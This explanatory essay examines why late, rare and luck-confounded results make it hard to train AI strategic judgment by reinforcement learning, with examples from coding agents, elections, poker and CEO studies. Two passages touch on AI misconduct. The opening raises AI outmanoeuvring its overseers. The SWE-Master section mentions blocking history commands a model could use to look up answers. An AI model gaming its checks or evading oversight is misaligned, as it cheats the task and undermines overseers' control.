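# Sparse, delayed and confounded feedback as an obstacle to training AI strategic judgment

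## What is the claim about AI and strategic judgment?

Strategic judgment is skill at choosing actions over months or years to reach a distant goal, against or alongside people who respond. Winning an election, building a firm and steering a negotiation between states all require it. AI systems have progressed fastest at a different kind of work, in which a computer can check the answer. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. The machine checks in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found no error. Some writers on AI think the same kind of training will not work for strategy, or not soon, because a strategist's results are few, come late, and depend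 on luck and circumstance as well as skill. If they are right, AI systems could do the work of mathematicians and engineers for some time before they could run a company or a campaign, or outmanoeuvre the people who oversee them.

### How a model learns from a coding task

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring what it tries and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A score that a program can compute easily and reliably is called a verifiable reward. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, write that the current wave of RL training began with OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

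*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete recipe for training a model on a typical task, repairing a bug. Each task starts with a bug report and a copy of the faulty project's code in a container, a sealed virtual computer that the trainers can duplicate as often as they like. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it submits a repair, within a limit of 150 turns or 90 minutes. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the start to scoring.

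A program then applies the repair and runs the project's tests. Some of them failed on the faulty code and should now pass. Others passed before and must still pass, in case the repair has broken something else. If every test passes, the attempt scores 1; if a single test fails, it scores 0. (A run that hits the limit with a working repair in place earns half.)

The change to the model rests on a comparison between attempts. Song and colleagues ran four attempts at each of 32 problems, 128 in all, for each batch of training. From the score of every attempt they subtracted the average score of the other three attempts at the same problem, which gives a number called the advantage:

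advantage = own score − average score of the other three

Suppose one of four attempts succeeds. Its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and each failed attempt gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the words and commands in the successful attempt more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries.

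Every step in an attempt receives the same score. If the model found the fault on turn 12 and wasted the next twenty turns, the update rewards the wasted turns as well as the discovery. Working out which earlier decisions caused a later result is called credit assignment. Here, training handles it mostly through repeated attempts, since useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures. Software also allows a more precise test, used in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), in which a program restores an attempt at an intermediate point and tries a different step from there.

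On a standard set of 500 bug reports, RL of this kind raised the share that Song and colleagues' larger model could resolve from 57.8% to 61.4%. The gain is modest for a procedure with fast scores, unlimited copies and an automatic judge. Even the automatic judge needed a safeguard, so Song and colleagues blocked two commands that display a project's history, which the model could have used to look up the answer.

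### What strategic judgment covers

The definition of strategic judgment depends on how long an undertaking lasts and on the other people involved. A campaign manager decides in spring which voters to court and which allies to win over first, but rivals adjust, and the votes aren't counted until November. A founder picks a market and finds out years later whether it was a good one. In a negotiation between states, a concession this year changes what the other side demands next year, and it may take a decade to find out that the treaty is worthless.

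Chess falls outside the definition, although it has an opponent who responds, because a game ends within hours and its rules never change. Designing a bridge also falls outside it because, although the bridge must stand for generations, engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made much the same distinction between products that people can evaluate on their own merits and strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried them out. They used it to argue that AI would have a smaller advantage over people in strategy than in engineering.

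Persuading one person in one conversation also falls outside the claim about strategy, and AI is already very good at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Across four experiments and 18,978 conversations, AI systems out-persuaded laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, and they moved opinion 4.6 points further than debaters who had not yet been coached. RL can use this kind of feedback because each conversation produces a score within minutes, there are thousands of conversations, and people are randomly assigned to persuaders. A campaign has to decide whom to talk to, about what and in what order, and it gets only one vote count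 at the end.

### Patel's statement of the claim

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and other scholars, set out the claim in June 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Patel says AI companies are betting that models trained on millions of verifiable tasks will acquire a general skill at planning and problem-solving and apply it to everything else. He thinks this bet leaves a puzzle about why models had improved much more slowly at using a computer as a person does than at code. Computer tasks such as clicking through websites to order a parcel or book a room are easy to verify.

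Patel's explanation is that a domain has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that many copies of a model can attempt the identical task at once in a simulator that behaves the same way every time. A thousand agents can each work on their own copy of the same code, but they cannot all go through the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon will detect the bots and block them. Patel told the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 30 June that attempts need to start from the same place so that, when one succeeds and another fails, the success can be attributed to what that attempt did differently.

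Developers can buy replicas of websites to train models on. Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a replica of a website and around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack, the office messaging service. Patel expects AI to get better at using computers quickly once it can build such replicas itself. But to help a candidate win an election, win a court case or build a business, a model has to act in the real world and wait perhaps months or years for the result. It can't then rerun events with one move changed and everything else the same. Patel asks what training environment could make an AI "as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson", who led the US Senate and later became president.

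This is thin evidence. Patel works outside the AI companies and called the idea a "totally naive theory" in the conversation with Sanderson. The essay also lists other reasons computer use might lag, such as a shortage of good visual training data. The mechanism is better supported than the puzzle because it appears in Song and colleagues' arithmetic, where subtracting the average of the other three scores makes sense only if all four attempts faced the same problem.

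In a stronger version of the claim, the shortage of feedback also limits the obvious substitutes for it. A developer with too few real elections to learn from might train a model on simulated ones, or have a second model grade its campaign plans. But the simulator must predict correctly how voters react, and the grader must distinguish good plans from bad ones. The developer would have to build both largely from the same limited record of real campaigns.

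### Five obstacles

The claim covers five separate obstacles: results are late, results are few, nobody can repeat an attempt from the same starting point, luck plays a large part, and circumstances confound the results. Johnson's record shows what each would mean for a training program. He ran for the Senate four times, in 1941, 1948, 1954 and 1960.

The horizon (the number of decisions or the time between an action and the result that scores it) is at most 150 turns in the bug-fixing task. A Senate campaign takes months, and the alliances behind it take years. A favour to a county boss might bring a benefit seven years later, with thousands of other decisions in between.

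Nineteen years also produce only four results, whereas Song and colleagues used 128 attempts in a single batch. The United States elects about 33 senators every two years, so it takes almost eight years to hold 128 Senate races, and each race is a different task.

No one can rerun Johnson's Texas campaign from January 1948 with different decisions. With no other attempts from the same starting point, there is no average to subtract from the campaign's score and no direct way to see which decisions mattered.

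Johnson's two close races show how much luck can affect a result. He lost in 1941 by 1,311 votes. He won the 1948 Democratic runoff by 87 votes out of 988,295, after one precinct added 202 ballots six days after the polls had closed, 200 of them for him. Scoring a win as 1 and a loss as 0 would mark the first campaign as a failure and the second as a success, although either could easily have gone the other way. If the late ballots were fraudulent, as many people suspected, the score would also have rewarded the fraud. Noise, the variation in results that is unrelated to the decision, averages out only when a learner has many attempts. In the coding task, trainers can also remove some of the noise directly. Song and colleagues discard an attempt when a container fails to start.

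Confounding is worse in one respect, because more data of the same kind does not remove it. It arises when a hidden circumstance influences both the decision and the result. Johnson won 85% of the vote in the 1954 general election, when the Democratic nominee in Texas could expect to win. A candidate in so safe a seat can win with a quiet campaign, but a candidate in danger of losing needs a more active one. A model trained on ten thousand such races, without data on which seats were safe, would find that quiet campaigns tend to win, and it might advise a candidate in danger to campaign quietly. Another ten thousand races would only make it more confident. Four attempts at the same bug avoid this problem because they all start from the same code.

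These obstacles are related. A developer who could replay the 1948 campaign a thousand times would have plenty of results, could average out the luck, and would remove the confounding, since every run would start from the same circumstances. Only the delay would remain, and a simulator that ran faster than real time would shorten it. Much of the claim therefore depends on whether anything can substitute for replay.

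### The strong and the weak reading

The strong version of the claim is that sparse, delayed and confounded feedback cannot train strategic judgment at all. The weak version is that it can, but that AI will acquire this judgment later and at higher cost than skill in mathematics or code.

The strong reading is hard to prove because it requires ruling out every way to learn the skill, including whichever one people use. Some people do seem to become good at politics after only a handful of campaigns, none of which they can replay. One AI system that reliably did better than experienced strategists would refute the strong reading.

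The weak reading requires only a gap, and the size of that gap can be estimated. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly said that building one training task costs $200 to $2,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. On the weak reading, an equally useful lesson in strategy should cost far more or take far longer. That reading would be wrong if models gained strategic skill as they got better at code, as the companies' bet implies.

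Patel holds the weak reading. In the June essay, Patel treats the companies' bet as an open empirical question and expects models to learn much of the missing skill on the job. By November, Patel expected a shorter delay. Patel (2026) forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, but maintained in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current systems were still worse than people at almost everything. The weak reading is compatible with a delay of either four years or forty, so most of the disagreement that matters is about how large each obstacle is.

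## Why do late and rare results make training slow?

A game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and that result alone doesn't show which moves mattered. Marvin Minsky described this credit-assignment problem in 1961. He thought that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit would work only where the decisions were nearly independent, and that programs learning this way would be weak problem-solvers. For harder tasks he favoured splitting the work into smaller goals and rewarding a program for reaching each one. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, still treat the problem as open where feedback takes weeks to arrive.

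Much of today's training is no more discriminating than the scheme Minsky doubted. In a typical agent task, such as the one in *Self-Credit* (2026), a model takes a series of actions, gives a final answer and receives a single reward of 1 or 0. The simplest training rule, REINFORCE, then changes the model's weights in this direction:

(R − b) × [∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇ log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + ∇ log π(a_T | s_T)]

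R is the reward, and b is a baseline, such as the average score of other attempts at the same task. The probability the model gave to its first action, a₁, in the situation it faced, s₁, is π(a₁ | s₁). Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) makes that action more likely. The brackets contain one such term for each of the T steps.

The result enters the formula only through R − b, which multiplies every term, so the bug-fixing model got credit for its wasted turns as well as its discovery. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, describes the reverse case, in which an agent makes one wrong move on its third turn and dozens of correct ones afterwards. When the attempt fails, all these moves receive the same penalty.

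### More steps require more attempts

Training can still find the decisive step by averaging over many attempts. How many attempts it needs depends on the number of other steps, because every step contributes to the updates of the same weights.

Suppose an attempt has T steps and only one of them affects the result. Each of the other steps pushes a given weight up or down by one unit at random. These independent pushes partly cancel, so together they add up to about √T units rather than T. The decisive step pushes the weight in the right direction by, say, half a unit on average. Averaging over n attempts leaves that half unit unchanged but shrinks the random part to about √(T/n). For the useful push to be twice as large as the random part, n must be about 16 × T. A task of 10 steps needs about 160 attempts, and a task of 1,000 steps needs about 16,000.

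The 16 comes from the size I assumed for the useful push, but the proportionality to T does not.

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) derives the same nearly linear growth in variance for any long task whose steps are roughly uncorrelated.

In principle, longer tasks need not slow training this much. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) proves that, for problems with a limited set of situations and actions, the number of attempts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A longer attempt also gives the learner more observations of what each action leads to. But the number of attempts needed still rises steeply with the number of situations, and negotiations and campaigns rarely repeat a situation.

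Salimans and colleagues avoided the growth differently, by changing the weights at random once before each attempt and scoring the whole attempt. This left one random choice to credit instead of T. On most of the Atari video games they tried, the method matched a standard one but used 3 to 10 times as much data. It suits a developer who can run Atari on 1,440 processors, but it is a poor choice where attempts are scarce.

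### How much one result can teach

Information theory sets a ceiling on what a learner can get from a yes/no result. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its result carries at most this many bits:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information when the success rate is 50%, but only about 0.08 bits when it is 1%, because the learner could predict failure every time and almost always be right. Models take in far more information per token (a word or part of a word) when they first learn to predict text. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord puts the maximum at 16 bits per token early in that training, falling to a few bits later. Zhang cites software agents that averaged about 131,000 tokens per attempt, and the pass or fail at the end of each attempt gives at most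 1 bit.

Low success rates are even more of a problem for methods that compare attempts within a group, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), because the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If the model succeeds with probability p, all K attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. For eight attempts at a task that the model solves 1% of the time, that probability is 92%, so only about 8% of groups contain a success. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that, with groups of 16, about 18.5% of groups fail completely at a success rate of 10%, but only 0.3% do at a rate of 30%. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that a model must succeed between 18% and 82% of the time for at least four in five groups to contain both successes and failures.

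In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), models performed worse when a larger share of their training problems produced only failures (a correlation of −0.86). Some of this correlation is expected, since weaker models fail more. According to *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026), developers respond by moving attempts to other tasks, looking for lessons in the failures, or correcting the failures using known answers. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts the model partway through a known solution, so that it has less left to do. These remedies suit mathematics, where somebody has usually written down the solution, but nobody has a checked solution to a problem like next year's election.

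A low success rate isn't the main difficulty with elections, though. A major-party candidate for president wins about half the time, so each result carries close to the full bit. The United States had held 60 presidential elections by 2024, and their winners therefore amount to at most 60 bits, less than Ord's ceiling for four tokens of text. (Polls and county returns contain much more, but they are not the final result.)

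A few bits may still be enough. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that calls itself speculative, points out that RL can produce large gains in as few as ten updates to a model. It attributes this to the fact that most of the information in ordinary text concerns incidental wording, whereas every bit of a reward concerns success at the task. But the essay also accepts that RL can change a model only slightly, and that the model must already succeed fairly often before RL begins. So 60 bits might be enough, but only if the language model has already absorbed most of a strategist's skill from books.

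### Waiting is different from having few results

Delay and rarity usually occur together, but they are separate problems. A researcher who sows 10,000 plots with different kinds of wheat must wait months for the harvest, but then gets 10,000 results at once. If conditions stay stable in the meantime, the main drawback of delay is the wait itself.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) quantifies the effect of delay using regret, the total reward that a learner loses compared with the best fixed choice. Delay adds to regret when the results follow stable probabilities, but multiplies it when an adversary can choose the results. Strategy lies between these cases, because opponents adapt and a lesson from one election may be out of date by the next.

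Enough attempts can make up for a delay. For tasks with several steps, Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, found methods whose regret grows roughly as √(K + D) in the more favourable settings, where K is the number of attempts and D is the sum of all the delays, counted in attempts. If every result arrives 100 attempts late, regret is about ten times what it would be without delay, but regret per attempt still shrinks towards zero as attempts accumulate. That delay is tolerable over a million attempts, but a learner limited to 60 would finish before seeing its first result.

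If a thousand copies of a model run in parallel and each attempt takes ten minutes, they produce 144,000 results a day. At that rate, 60 results take 36 seconds. The 16,000 attempts in the earlier example of a 1,000-step task would take under three hours, whereas 16,000 presidential elections would take 64,000 years.

### The standard remedies and what they require

RL researchers have three long-established ways to get more from each attempt.

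Discounting gives an action less credit for results that come much later. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. Salimans and colleagues note that discounting greatly reduces noise when actions have short-lived effects, as in Atari games, but biases the learner when the effects last. For example, it would train a politician to ignore a favour that brings a benefit seven years later.

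A value function is a learned prediction of the final result from the current situation. If a campaign's predicted chance of winning rises from 40% to 55% after a debate, the decisions made for that debate get a credit of 0.15 before the vote takes place. Over a whole attempt, these changes add up to the difference between the final result and the first prediction. The method depends on good predictions, which a model usually learns from many finished attempts that passed through similar situations. Zhang reports that accurate value functions are hard to train for language models, which is one reason GRPO does without them.

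In branching, the technique in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, the trainer runs several continuations from a saved step and compares their results instead of relying on a prediction. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, does this at steps within a mathematical solution. Branching gets its accuracy from extra attempts at every step it tests, and it requires a saved state that includes everything relevant to the result.

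Zhang proves that comparing actions from a properly restored state gives an unbiased estimate of an action's effect, and shows that a log alone may not contain enough information to estimate it. Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B based on a fact missing from the log, and always succeeds. Perhaps A would have worked every time and B only half the time, or the reverse. The log would be the same either way, so no analysis of it could show which action was better.

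### Does replay matter as much as a checkable answer?

Patel's idea that a domain must be "grindable" amounts to saying that training needs branching, or at least many starts from the same point. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel argues that models need replay because they learn so little from each attempt. A model needs thousands of comparable attempts to learn what a person might learn from one failed checkout.

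Research on credit assignment supports treating replay and verification as separate problems. Of 42 methods that Zhang examined closely, 19 were designed to cope with limited replay and 32 with the difficulty of checking intermediate steps. The computer-use example is weaker support, because computer use differs from coding in too many other ways. Patel notes that an hour of video is about a million tokens, which would slow progress even if websites could be replayed perfectly. A better test would be to train the same model on the same computer tasks with and without resettable copies of the sites.

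Training also doesn't strictly need the simulator Patel calls for, which would behave identically every time. Zhang's proof allows chance events to differ between branches, which may add noise but doesn't bias the comparison. Many similar cases can also replace exact replay. Patel's own essay describes Cursor Tab, a code-completion model that learns from more than 400 million requests a day by predicting which suggested edits programmers will accept. No one reruns those requests, or the conversations in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

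Developers can get many comparable attempts by replaying the same situation or by collecting a large number of cases. Autocomplete 
provides the large number, and software allows both. National elections are rare and can't be replayed, so Patel's conclusion about politics is sounder than the computer-use example he draws it from.

### Recent work on long-running agents

Researchers are working hard on the problem of tasks with many steps. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks for language-model agents. They found that, in both training and evaluation, a single result at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps. Chen and colleagues also warn that training and evaluation signals may share mistaken assumptions about what counts as progress.

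Giving every step in an attempt the same reward can be enough when tasks are short. In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) used this method to train a model with 3 billion weights to cross a frozen lake, represented as a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice. It outperformed a model with 72 billion weights that hadn't had this training by 50%, although results varied a lot between training runs. For longer tasks, Zhang describes an "echo trap", in which agents trained this way settle into repeating themselves because the updates are too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones.

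One response is to assign credit by combining a score for the whole attempt with comparisons between individual steps. The method in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the mixture according to how improbable the model's response was at each step. It needed no extra attempts and had the highest average success rate of the methods compared on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

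Some of the noise comes from wording rather than from decisions. An agent may write 30 words of reasoning before it moves left, and ordinary training rewards all 30. *RLiD* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) instead had a model pick actions from a menu, then used its successful attempts to teach an ordinary text-writing model. The full procedure reached 99.3% success on ALFWorld in 12.7 hours of processor time, against 86.6% in 17.3 hours for standard RL on the same model. The menu and a compact memory also helped the agent in ways unrelated to credit assignment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better credit assignment. The paper also notes that the method doesn't identify which decision in an attempt caused the result.

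*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) addresses that question with a value function. It finds that a value function can predict results well overall but still rank individual actions poorly, especially those far from the end, and this weakness matters for strategy. The paper's remedy, SCALE, predicts the chance of eventual success, credits each action with the change in that chance, and relies less on the prediction where it is less reliable. SCALE improved performance on five sets of agent tasks with three models.

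Branching has also been tested on delayed consequences. Bansal and colleagues restarted a simulated wholesale business from states saved in the morning, and 8 of the 16 groups of attempts contained the mix of successes and failures that training needs.

These methods make better use of each attempt, but they still need many attempts. ALFWorld tasks last at most 50 steps, and a single round of training in *RLiD* used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. The total of 128 attempts is more than twice the number of presidential elections the United States has held.

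## Why is it hard to separate skill from luck in a result?

A campaign can win because it made good decisions, because it was lucky, or because it was far ahead from the start. Luck adds noise, which a developer can reduce by collecting more results. An early lead is a confounder if it also influences which tactics the campaign chooses. To remove its effect, the developer needs either a record of who was ahead or tactics chosen without regard to the lead.

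### How many contests does it take to see past luck?

Suppose a party wants to know whether holding extra rallies raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. In the cleanest test, the party picks campaigns at random to hold the rallies and compares their share of wins with everyone else's. The number of contests needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

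p₁ is the chance of winning without the rallies, and p₂ is the chance with them. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if rallies make no difference, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The term in square brackets measures the noise, which is greatest when the contest is evenly matched.

The formula gives about 1,560 contests in each group for a rise from 50% to 55%, and about 9,800 for a rise from 50% to 52%. At the rate the United States holds Senate races, the first test would take about 190 years and the second almost 1,200. With only 60 contests, 30 in each group, the test would be as reliable only if the rallies raised the chance of winning from 50% to about 82%.

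A learner can act on less certainty than that. With 30 contests in each group and a true difference of 5 percentage points, the better choice comes out ahead about 65% of the time (counting a tie as half), so a learner with only one such batch would draw the wrong lesson about a third of the time. Reinforcement learning uses such weak evidence by changing the model slightly after each batch and relying on thousands of batches to cancel the mistakes.

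Five points may also overstate the effect of a single tactic. Martin (2019) describes field experiments that assigned campaign activity at random and found effects on vote choice that were either very small or very short-lived. In one, a candidate for governor ran some television advertisements at random, and their effect on voting intentions vanished within a week.

### How a helpful tactic can look harmful

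Historical records are cheaper than experiments, but the campaigns in them chose their own tactics. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 campaigns, half are behind and half are ahead. Without attack advertising, those behind win 20% of the time and those ahead win 80%. Attack advertising raises the win rate by 5 percentage points in both groups, but 80% of the campaigns behind use it, compared with 20% of those ahead.

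| Position | Wins with attack advertising | Wins without it |
|---|---|---|
| Behind | 100 of 400 (25%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Ahead | 85 of 100 (85%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All campaigns | 185 of 500 (37%) | 340 of 500 (68%) |

Attack advertising helps in the first two rows, but in the bottom row it appears to hurt by 31 points. With 1,000 campaigns, the margin of error on that figure is about 6 points. With a million campaigns, it would be about 0.2 points, and an analyst who had only the bottom row would be almost certain, wrongly, that attack advertising hurts.

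An analyst who knows which campaigns were behind can compare campaigns in similar positions and recover the 5 points. Knowing enough to do this is hard, even with a great deal of data. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested this in *Close Enough?* using 663 advertising experiments at Facebook. The company had randomly withheld an advertisement from some users in each experiment, so the results showed each campaign's true effect. The researchers then set those users aside and tried to estimate the same effect from Facebook's ordinary records, by comparing people who had seen the advertisement with similar people who happened not to.

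Gordon and colleagues had billions of observations and more than 5,000 facts about each user. In the experiments, the median campaign raised purchases by 5%, but the better of their two statistical methods estimated 24%. For visits to the advertiser's pages, the true figure was 29% and the estimate was 83%. Facebook's system shows advertisements to people it predicts will respond, and its records leave out much of the information behind each choice. Gordon and colleagues therefore blame missing data more than weak methods.

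Political campaigns add a complication because their position changes from week to week. A candidate who drops in the polls may start attacking, so an analyst should adjust for the polls. But last week's attacks also moved this week's polls, so adjusting for the polls hides part of the effect of those attacks. Blackwell, in *Estimating dynamic treatment regimes*, instead gives more weight to campaigns whose choices were unusual for their circumstances, such as one that attacked while comfortably ahead. In 68 elections for senator and governor, the usual adjustment for polls gave an estimate that each additional week of negative advertising added 0.37 points to Democratic candidates' share of the vote, while the weighted estimate was 0.91 points.

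Blackwell (2013), in *A Framework for Dynamic Causal Inference in Political Science*, applied the same approach to elections from 2002 to 2006 and found that negative advertising helped Democrats who did not already hold the office and hurt those who did. Earlier studies had not found a benefit. The weights give the right answer only if the data include every circumstance that influenced both the advertising and the vote. Blackwell and Yamauchi (2024), in *The Effect of Political Advertising after Citizen's United*, call the need for this assumption unfortunate. A campaign's private polls, for instance, could affect its choice of tactics without appearing in the data.

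### What changes when a model chooses its own actions?

Confounding in this strict sense is a problem of learning from records. In reinforcement learning, a model samples its own actions at random, with probabilities that depend on what it observes. It may attack more often when it observes that it is behind, but a circumstance it can't observe can't influence which action it samples. The update rule accounts for the probabilities the model used in each situation. A poor baseline makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them.

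If the model attacked in half of the imaginary races, whether it was behind or ahead, it would win 55% of the races in which it attacked and 50% of the others. The 31-point illusion would disappear, leaving the true 5-point difference. But detecting that difference would still take about 1,560 races in each group. Recording who was ahead at the start would reduce that to about 1,000, because some of the apparent luck came from differences in starting position.

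Conditions also change between elections. If a model happened to attack more often in years when its party was popular, training would give the attacks too much credit unless the trainers compared races from the same year. Opponents adapt too, so a 190-year test would average over effects that had long since disappeared.

A language model also starts with what it learned from text, and most writing about strategy describes choices that people did not make at random. A model could therefore learn the mistaken lesson about attack advertising from books and news reports before its first campaign. Reinforcement learning could correct the mistake, given enough campaigns.

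### Subtracting luck in poker

Knowing who was ahead removed some of the noise from the imaginary races. In poker, researchers can take this much further, and they need to. When the program Claudico played four professionals in 2015, the match took seven days and 80,000 hands. Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, according to Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*. Their method subtracts luck from each hand:

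adjusted result = chips won + sum over chance events of (expected value before the event − value after it)

Suppose a player's position is worth 10 chips on average before the dealer turns over the last card, and 40 chips afterwards. The card brought 30 chips of luck, so if the player wins 50 chips, the correction lowers the result to 20. After a bad card, the correction raises the result. Because the odds of each card are known, the corrections average exactly zero over all the cards that might have come up. The adjusted results therefore have the right average even if the estimates of a position's value are poor, although poor estimates remove less of the luck.

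AIVAT treats a player's own random choices in the same way, if the researchers know the player's strategy. (Good poker players bluff at random so that opponents can't predict them.) It also averages over all the private cards the player might have held, since an opponent who couldn't see them would have acted the same. In no-limit Texas hold'em, Burch and colleagues reduced the standard deviation of results by 68%. The number of hands a test needs is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it needs only about a tenth as many. *PokerSkill* (2026), which evaluated language models at poker, reports that 5,000 hands with AIVAT were as informative as about 150,000 without it.

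The correction can reverse the apparent result of a match. The poker program Pluribus lost chips overall in an experiment against five professionals at a time, but its AIVAT-corrected results showed that it was playing at a superhuman level. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, confirm that conclusion but use the same 10,000 hands to show that the correction can also give false results. When they chose the estimates of each position's value after seeing the results, they could make every player appear to win by an enormous margin, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. Other choices could make any given player a statistically significant winner or loser. They conclude that researchers must choose the estimates before looking at the results.

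Few chance events in politics have known odds, unlike the draw of a card. An analyst could subtract the effect of those that do, such as a lottery for the order of names on a ballot, from an election result. But nobody knows the odds of a recession, a scandal or an opponent's illness, or has a complete list of the events that might have happened instead.

A wrong guess about the odds of a chance event would bias the correction for luck. Suppose a scandal reduces a candidate's chance of winning by 20 points, and an analyst thinks 10% of candidates have scandals when the true figure is 30%. The analyst's corrections should average zero, but they would add 4 points to the average candidate's score, which is almost as large as the effect of attack advertising in the example. Candidates may also cause some of what the analyst treats as luck. If careless candidates have more scandals, correcting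 for scandals as bad luck would remove the penalty for carelessness, and training a model on the corrected scores would not teach it to be careful.

### How much of a firm's success is due to its chief executive?

Business offers more results than politics, since thousands of firms report their profits every year. Management researchers use these results to estimate the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in firms' profitability associated with who is chief executive, after accounting for the year, the industry and the firm. According to Carrier Management (2015), Markus Fitza studied the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012 and argued that most of the performance credited to chief executives could be due to chance.

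Fitza's argument is based on an experiment that Quigley and Graffin (2017) describe and repeat in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*. With real profits, Fitza found a CEO effect of 17.7%. Fitza then replaced the profits with random numbers, which no executive could have influenced, and the same method still gave an effect of 13.3%. Subtracting the part that chance could explain left an effect of between 3.9% and 5.0%.

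The method finds an effect in random numbers because it calculates a separate average for each executive, and the average of a few random numbers usually differs from the overall average. Quigley and Graffin's version of the data had 20,348 annual results for 3,627 executives at 1,399 firms, or fewer than six years per executive. Once each firm has its own average, the executives add another 2,228 averages. Fitting that many to 20,348 random numbers should account for about 11% of the variation by chance alone (2,228 divided by 20,348), and Quigley and Graffin's random data gave 11.0%.

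They argue that Fitza should have used a standard correction for the number of averages, which reduces the CEO effect to zero in the random data but leaves 13.0% in the real data. With multilevel modelling, the method they prefer, they find an effect of 0.1% in the random data and about 22% in the real data. This answers the original experiment well, but Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method researchers use.

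A realistic model of luck has to allow for luck that lasts. The random numbers in the original experiment were independent of one another, but a real boom may continue for most of an executive's time in charge. In that case, more years under the same executive don't average the luck away. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, allow for this by keeping each leader's years together and shuffling the order in which an organisation's leaders served. If leaders matter, good and bad periods should match the real terms of office better than the shuffled ones.

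By this test, Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance. They found clear evidence that sports coaches matter, perhaps because coaches compete many times a season under fixed rules. For national leaders, only 3 of 1,000 shuffled orders fitted economic growth as well as the real order did. Berry and Fowler attribute about 24% of the variation in growth within countries to differences between leaders, but they found little evidence of any effect in democracies alone.

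The dispute over chief executives is unresolved. A 2022 replication listed in FORRT's *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance* generally confirmed a high CEO effect in a much larger sample, but a larger sample can't show how long luck lasts. Berry and Fowler's test is the most convincing of these on that point because it takes the runs of good and bad years from real data instead of assuming a pattern.

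Even a large effect wouldn't provide a usable score for training. Berry and Fowler can say that some national leaders are better for growth than others, but they can't estimate any one leader's effect with confidence. Easterly and Pennings (2025), in *Leader value added*, tried to identify the good leaders and concluded that average growth during a leader's time in office is "mostly useless" for this. Few leaders stood out after the necessary adjustments, and many of those who did were surprises. Yet a developer might use a simple final result like average growth in office as a reward.

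### Why the biggest winners are often not the most skilled

A developer might train a model to imitate extremely successful people instead of scoring every attempt. This would work fairly well if results were the sum of skill and luck, and luck varied equally for everyone. The top performers would be less skilled than their results suggested, but still more skilled on average than the people below them.

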